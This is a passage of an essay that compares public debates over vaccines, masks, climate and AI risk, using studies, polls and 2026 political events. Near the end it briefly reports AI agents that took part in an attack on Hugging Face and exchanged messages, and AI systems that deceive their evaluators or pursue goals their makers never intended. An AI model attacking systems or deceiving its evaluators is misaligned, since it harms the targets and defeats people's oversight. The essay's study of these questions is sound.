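People can also divide over a risk when no industry is paying for doubt. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer. American health officials recommended vaccinating children against hepatitis B in the 1990s without political controversy, but a furious one followed their 2006 recommendation to vaccinate 11- and 12-year-old girls against HPV. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the difference largely to how parents first heard about the vaccines.

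State health boards added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots children need for school, in routine decisions that few people noticed, and parents learned about it from their doctors. Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, wanted to establish it before a rival arrived, so it asked for a fast-track review. Only women's risk of cervical cancer was serious enough to qualify, so regulators at first approved the vaccine only for girls and women. Merck then paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory. A group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion ran the campaign.

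News reports presented the vaccine debate as a fight between religious conservatives and liberals. Dozens of states considered making the vaccine compulsory, and all but one rejected the idea. Yet religious groups had said publicly that they wouldn't oppose the vaccine if legislatures didn't require it.

In *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested part of this explanation in an experiment. Balanced information about the vaccine made people with opposing values disagree more. But people of all outlooks gave great weight to public health experts, and the division disappeared when both sides got the same impression of what the experts thought.

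Kahan reports that 33% of girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV vaccine course by 2013, while hepatitis B vaccine coverage had been around 90% even during the HPV dispute. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because many states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school and almost none required the HPV vaccine. Some of the gap therefore reflects the requirement and not distrust. Some parents may also have found the HPV vaccine harder to accept because it made them think about an 11-year-old's future sex life.

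Hepatitis B has since become a better test because its politics changed while the virus remained just as dangerous. PhillyVoice's *Newborn vaccination against hepatitis B declined* (2026) describes a study of over 12 million American births. The share of newborns who got the vaccine peaked at 83.5% in February 2023 and fell to 73.2% by August 2025. It dropped below the expected level after July 2023, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made misleading claims about the vaccine on a popular podcast. The researchers don't attribute the decline to any one cause, and they also mention the wider arguments about childhood vaccines that followed COVID-19.

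Kennedy later became health secretary and replaced the members of the government's vaccine committee. *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. A month later, KFF found that 85% of Democrats but only 61% of Republicans were confident that the vaccine was safe. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) reports that newborn coverage in a separate set of records fell from about 80% in 2020–2022 to 65.6% by June 2026.

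Kahan's explanation for the early calm still looks right, but expert committees could keep the vaccine out of party politics only as long as politicians didn't interfere with them.

### Do elites push experts aside?

Robin Hanson, the economist who disputed Miller's account of an AI race, thinks important debates go wrong because the wrong people take them over. In *Experts Versus Elites*, he describes experts as people who know a subject in detail and elites as people with general prestige, including leaders, celebrities and newspaper columnists. When a subject becomes prominent, elites discuss it among themselves and form an opinion. The experts then quickly agree and pretend they had agreed all along.

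If this is right, attention makes arguments worse. In *Yet More Elites Vs Experts*, Hanson says that experts speak precisely and accept pointed criticism, while elites speak more vaguely and emotionally and tolerate less of it. He concedes that the elite style may help people manage alliances and conflicts. In *Experts vs. Elites*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that good leaders have real skills, such as giving people the jobs that suit them. She suspects that Hanson's category of elites comes more from resentment than from observation.

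Hanson's example is the early pandemic, and the dispute over masks is a useful test. In early 2020 the WHO said that healthy people outside medical settings did not need masks, and America's surgeon general told the public to stop buying them. UnHerd (2020) explains that officials were planning for a virus that behaved like influenza, that studies of masks against influenza had mixed results, and that hospitals needed the supply. In April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public places such as shops, and the WHO broadened its advice in June.

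Hanson has said that no particularly new information prompted the change, and strong evidence did come late. According to The New Atlantis' *Invaluable Servants, Impossible Masters*, researchers had published only two randomised trials of masks a year and a half into the pandemic, and only one was properly designed to test whether masks prevent community spread. That trial, in villages in Bangladesh, found that surgical masks reduced infections but cloth ones did not. According to a summary of their book by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee conclude that experts spoke of consensus in public while admitting in private that the evidence was limited.

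But by April officials had learned that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, so it no longer made sense to reserve masks for people who were coughing, and the CDC gave this as its reason. American elites also disagreed with each other about masks, so experts had no single elite view to adopt. Scientific American notes that politicians and celebrities appeared in public without masks well after officials had explained the benefits. Hanson may still be right that sudden attention pushes experts to sound surer than they are, but party conflict explains the bitterness of the dispute better than his theory does.

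### Scoring the debates

Anyone can pick examples like these to suit either argument. The Discourse Quality Index allows a more systematic comparison, because researchers score every speech in a debate by the same rules. One of its scales measures how a speaker treats opposing arguments. Suppose some residents of the town below the dam say that repairing the dam would bankrupt the town. A speaker who ignores this argument scores 0, one who mentions it only to mock it scores 1, one who reports it neutrally scores 2, and one who grants that it has some force scores 3. Two people independently score some of the same speeches to check that the results don't depend on the scorer.

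In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner and three colleagues used the index to compare debates in the parliaments of Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Politicians treated each other with more respect on issues that did not deeply divide the parties. They were also more respectful in upper houses than in lower ones, and more respectful in Switzerland, where the main parties govern together, than in countries where one side governs and the other opposes it. Politicians were more respectful behind closed doors, but in public they gave fuller reasons and appealed more often to the common good.

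Steiner and his colleagues sorted issues by how deeply they divided the parties, not by how much harm was at stake. Their results support the conflict argument only if serious risks tend to divide parties, which some do not. In March 2020, the US Senate voted 96–0 for about $2 trillion in pandemic relief, but the parties were soon fighting over masks and business closures during the same pandemic. Relief gave nearly everyone something immediately and postponed the cost, whereas closures immediately took away some people's income.

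### Is it the danger or the cost?

Serious risks could have worse debates even if seriousness did no harm. A larger danger usually needs a more expensive response and also worries people more, so actual seriousness, perceived seriousness and the cost of action tend to rise together. Suppose that 80% of serious risks are expensive to deal with, but only 20% of minor ones are. Suppose also that debates go badly for 70% of expensive risks and 20% of cheap ones, however serious the risks are. The shares of bad debates are then

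serious risks: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

minor risks: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

Debates about serious risks would go badly twice as often, though only the cost made any difference.

The best way to separate the effect of a danger from the effect of its remedy is to keep the danger the same and change the remedy. In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans a scientific forecast of global warming, with either government regulation or free-market technology as the solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was regulation, and 55% did when it was technology. The experiment was small and measured belief rather than a whole debate, but it shows that people can doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed solution.

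Another way to test this is to compare countries. Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues found in 2018 that conservative views were much more strongly linked to doubt about climate change in the United States than in most of the 24 other countries they studied. The link also tended to be stronger where emissions per person were high, and people there probably have more to lose from cutting them. Countries differ in other ways, such as their party systems and media, but warming threatens some countries more than the United States and others less.

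These results suggest that how a measure's burdens are distributed predicts a poor debate better than how serious the risk is. Burdens are still an incomplete explanation, because masks and the HPV vaccine were both cheap and both caused bitter disputes. Threats to people's freedom or values could count as burdens too, but they are easy to find once a quarrel has begun, and a theory that counts all of them can explain any debate without predicting one. Even compulsion, a burden that anyone could have foreseen, doesn't reliably cause conflict, since states required the hepatitis B vaccine for years with little protest. Whether parties and rival groups have taken sides seems to matter separately from the burdens a measure imposes.

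A larger study could test this by drawing risks at random from published lists, as Hammitt and colleagues did when they compared Europe with America. One group of researchers would assess how serious each risk is, how much it would cost to address and who would pay, without knowing how the debate had gone. Another group would score the debates. Nobody appears to have done this. Grave dangers that are cheap to fix and minor dangers that are expensive to fix are unusual, but they would be the most informative cases.

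## Has the debate about AI risk got better or worse?

People who argue about AI risk have much better evidence than they had before 2023. But American politicians have started to treat the subject as a partisan issue, and people on every side spend a lot of time questioning each other's motives. Nobody seems to have assessed the whole debate using one set of criteria. Researchers have counted the topics of news articles and speeches, but those counts are a poor measure of how well people argue. The evidence on whether people give good reasons and answer their opponents is mostly individual examples.

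### A small argument becomes a large one

Before 2023, newspapers mostly treated AI as business or technology news. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises a study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, which found that articles discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks but were generally more specific about the risks. The argument about catastrophe took place mainly among a few people on blogs and at workshops, and political parties took little interest in it. The participants often answered each other in detail, as Yudkowsky and Karnofsky did in 2013, but they had few real systems to observe and relied on analogies and trends.

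ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought far more people into the debate. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites. Coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release, focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI with danger more often.

More attention did not always bring better reasons. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a single sentence about how much priority the risk deserved, with no reasons given. It would score 0 for justification on the Discourse Quality Index, though many of its signatories had given their reasons elsewhere. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in a September 2024 search, and judged many of the claims bold but unsubstantiated. Some papers defined dangerous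 AI by its consciousness, which nobody can observe from outside. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't apply to Bengio's argument, which only requires a system that pursues a goal. The review left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

Researchers in AI safety seldom work with those in AI ethics, which deals with problems such as bias and unfair treatment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers from the two fields, published from 2020 to 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. This is only indirect evidence about engagement, because people can read and answer each other's work without writing papers together. *Why do Experts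 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* provides more direct evidence, as many of the AI experts in it hardly knew the main ideas in AI safety.

### How parties and the press divided

Left-wing and right-wing American news outlets emphasised different AI risks before party leaders fought over them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms in 7,893 American articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 37% of articles from left-wing outlets and 26% of those from right-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25% of articles from left-wing outlets and 36% of those from right-wing ones, but right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets meant harms such as mortgage software that rejected applicants of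 colour.

Right-wing outlets were also the ones that wrote about AI causing extinction or escaping control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots. This contrast comes from examples rather than a count, and the sample had only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. It still suggests that catastrophic risk had not become a left-wing cause by 2024.

Parties in other countries disagree about AI too. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see what politicians said about AI and work. Of the mentions of proposed responses, 55% were about investing in AI or making it easier to use, 22% about regulating or restricting it, 21% about training and only 2% about compensating workers. The mainstream and radical right wanted few limits, the radical left most clearly supported restrictions,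 and green parties were evenly split. Parties are expected to disagree about policy, so these differences don't show that the debate is bad. The study also covers only jobs, and no comparable count of speeches about catastrophic risk seems to exist.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who study AI's present harms have long worried that talk of extinction makes those harms harder to fix. Some experts said so before ChatGPT came out, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

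The strongest version of this argument is about institutions, not about how many worries one person can hold. A legislature has limited time, and a company would often rather discuss a future machine than the one it sells now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in steps: talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer attention towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. Meanwhile, according to the argument, nobody helps victims of faulty facial recognition such as Robert Williams.

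Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first steps lack evidence. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the funding and the worry. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and people from civil society. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers have reason to check this argument, which they can do without trusting him.

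The policy record is mixed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. But at the Bletchley summit that year, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic or related dangers. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the House scheduled a vote on a more immediate problem, protecting households from the energy costs of data centres, while its Speaker opposed emergency legislation on AI safety.

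Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

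Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, depending on the experiment. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

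| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
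| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of 69 tests would seem to show an effect even if there were none. The table shows only one fall, which narrowly misses that threshold, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

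Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines. The strongest version of the distraction claim is about editors, donors and legislators, who might still shift their time and money over several years.

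Distraction would also be worthwhile if the catastrophic risk were large enough. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. How much attention those risks deserve depends on how likely they are, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

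### Hype, panic and profit

Critics also accuse AI companies of warning about catastrophe to help themselves. The warnings make their products sound powerful enough to invest in, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large companies. Flux asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than fixing the harm they do now.

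This could explain some of what executives say, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about AI before today's leading AI companies existed. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, which would be odd if it wanted strict rules to shut out competitors. Trump, by contrast, asked why executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

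A motive affects how much a person's word is worth as evidence, but it can't make the claim false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. If an executive would be equally likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, her warning should leave that estimate at 10%. It should not lower it. Now suppose a researcher would resign in protest with probability 20% if the danger was real and 5% if it wasn't. His resignation should raise the estimate to

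0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.31, or about 31%.

These numbers are invented, and someone who resigns may be sincere but wrong. If anyone can check an argument, readers don't need to discount it in this way because of who makes it.

Other critics call the alarm a "technopanic", an exaggerated public fear of a new technology. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared it to earlier panics over electric lighting and cars. Past panics are a good reason for some initial doubt, but people who list them tend to leave out the warnings that proved right. Hansen and Tickner found that many supposed false alarms were real dangers.

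Andreessen also makes arguments about AI itself, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. One is that claims nobody can test are closer to religion than to science, which is similar to Khlaaf's objection. Another is that the fear of AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly. The second argument fails because a system can skillfully pursue a goal its makers never meant it to have, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

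*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) offers a more useful kind of scepticism. It challenges recent versions of the argument that capable systems will seek power, and says that the level of policy interest in existential risk requires a correspondingly strong argument. That standard seems right for a ban on superintelligence but too demanding for a cheap measure such as incident reporting.

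People who worry about AI make a similar charge against sceptics, many of whom profit from fast development. Andreessen, for example, is a donor to Leading the Future. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes another investor, Brad Gerstner, who accused people of using "hyperbolic scare tactics" to hide a political agenda. Their financial interest is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong. It also can't explain the views of academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, or of campaigners who dislike both the companies and the talk of extinction.

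A speaker's motives matter most when only insiders can check the claim. When OpenAI says it has fixed a security flaw, for example, outsiders must take its word unless independent evaluators can check the fix. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. Greer also called for strict regulation.

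### The "hoax" and the unlikely allies

Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown within a few days of each other in September 2026. Trump responded on 14 September with six social media posts. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming elections.

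A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word shifts the argument from what AI might do to who is behind the warnings. Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder interpretation. Truthout quotes him as saying Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson was rejecting a flat prediction, but Coxon had said there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die if companies did not slow down, which is a conditional warning. Schubert had noticed people confusing these two kinds of claim ten years earlier. Trump was less absolute when he spoke by phone to a technology conference that day. CBN reports that he repeated the word "hoax" but added that "we have to be a little bit careful".

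The next day, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both spoke against the AI industry at an event in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes AI as "scrambling traditional political alliances". In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist for The Blaze wrote that he shared Sanders's fears about AI but expected to disagree with him about solutions.

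Sanders and Bannon both worried about AI but wanted different policies. Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence and hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories and restrictions on sharing chips and knowledge with China. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) add in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon would prefer Trump to act alone, because legislation would take too long. Sanders and Bannon would struggle to agree on a law, but their alliance makes it harder to dismiss concern about AI as a Democratic invention. If Merkley and Stecula are right that voters react against the other party's leaders, a few well-known Republicans who share the concern may help the debate more than many more Democrats would.

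Both sides also mix catastrophic risk with complaints about data centres. Trump claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he called objections to data centres part of the same campaign as the warnings about AI. Campaigners gain supporters by combining the issues. But evidence about a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills doesn't show whether people will keep control of AI, or vice versa. Someone who treats these as one question can end up believing AI threatens extinction because she dislikes a data centre, or dismissing that threat because she wants the jobs a data centre brings.

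Arguments among ordinary people are harder to judge. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied 21 communities on the social platform Reddit that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI. Fifteen were against it, four were in favour and two were mixed. The researchers looked for polarised communities, so the sample isn't representative of Reddit as a whole, but it does show that people can easily find places to discuss AI without meeting opponents.

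### Better evidence, worse manners

| Measure | Before 2023 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Long arguments among few people | Many more arguments, some only a sentence long | Detailed bills and reports, but also slogans | Examples |
| Engagement with opponents | Often close | Safety and ethics researchers mostly apart | Some direct replies, many attacks on motives | Co-authorship for researchers, otherwise examples |
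| Use of evidence | Analogies and trends | Large surveys and early safety tests | Real incidents and outside investigations | Examples and one review of papers |
| Division by party | Very little | Different emphases in the news | Sharper among American leaders, with exceptions | News analysis to 2024, then examples |

The debate has improved most clearly in its evidence. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could only guess how a capable system might misbehave. In 2026, outside investigators counted the agents that took part in a real attack and read the messages they exchanged. Some disagreements have also become testable, such as whether systems deceive their evaluators less often as developers improve them.

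The debate has worsened most clearly in how American leaders talk about AI risk. Trump's posts will probably reach many more people than any technical report, and Republicans who accept that the danger is real now have to contradict their president. But the parties have not fully divided over the issue. A bill to ensure people can switch AI systems off has supporters in both parties, and regulation is popular with Republican and Democratic voters.

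Polls on whether AI could endanger humankind have held steady, which suggests that better evidence has not yet changed many minds. People on both sides could make it easier to learn from the next incident by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, Johnson could name the kind of incident that would persuade him to support a law, and Sanders could say what test results would persuade him to lift a ban.
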